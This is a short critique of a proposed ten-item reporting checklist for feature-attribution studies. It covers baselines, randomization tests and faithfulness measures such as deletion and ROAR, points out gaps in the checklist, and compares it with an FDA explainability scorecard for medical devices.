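In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency maps, Shapley values and similar scores. The checklist comes from two researchers and is not an agreed standard.

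| Item | What authors should state | Bearing on data or model |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training data and the exact output they explain | Fixes which network the claim is about |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how they processed the map for display | Small, though showing only the size of scores can leave little but an outline |
| R3 | The baseline they compare the input with | Affects which parts of the input can get a score at all |
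| R4 | How they fill in missing features | Can decide whether features the model ignores get credit |
| R5 | The path or sampling scheme | Little |
| R6 | Which mathematical properties the method has | Little |
| R7 | Approximations, sample sizes and random seeds | Little |
| R8 | The result of at least one randomization test | Direct |
| R9 | A measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability | Direct, but depends on the measure |
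| R10 | Known ways the method can fail in this setting | Direct if they include correlated features or unrealistic inputs |

R9 has a gap because it allows either a deletion test or ROAR as the measure of faithfulness. In the X-ray case, a deletion test would support a map that highlights the marker, but the same map could score badly on ROAR, which retrains the model.

The checklist comes with two filled-in examples, which show how little detail an author can give and still complete it. The credit-risk example gives the similarity between the scores and those from random weights as below 0.1, and includes a measure of faithfulness but none of stability, although R9 calls for both. For an image classifier, the entry is only that the method passed the randomization test, without a figure. I would also have authors write down the claim that the map is supposed to support and compare an erasure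 with an equal edit elsewhere, since none of the ten items covers either.

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration had earlier proposed a scorecard for medical devices, covering consistency, plausibility, fidelity to the model and usefulness. A map that correctly showed the network's reliance on the ward marker would score badly on plausibility, because a radiologist would mark the lungs.
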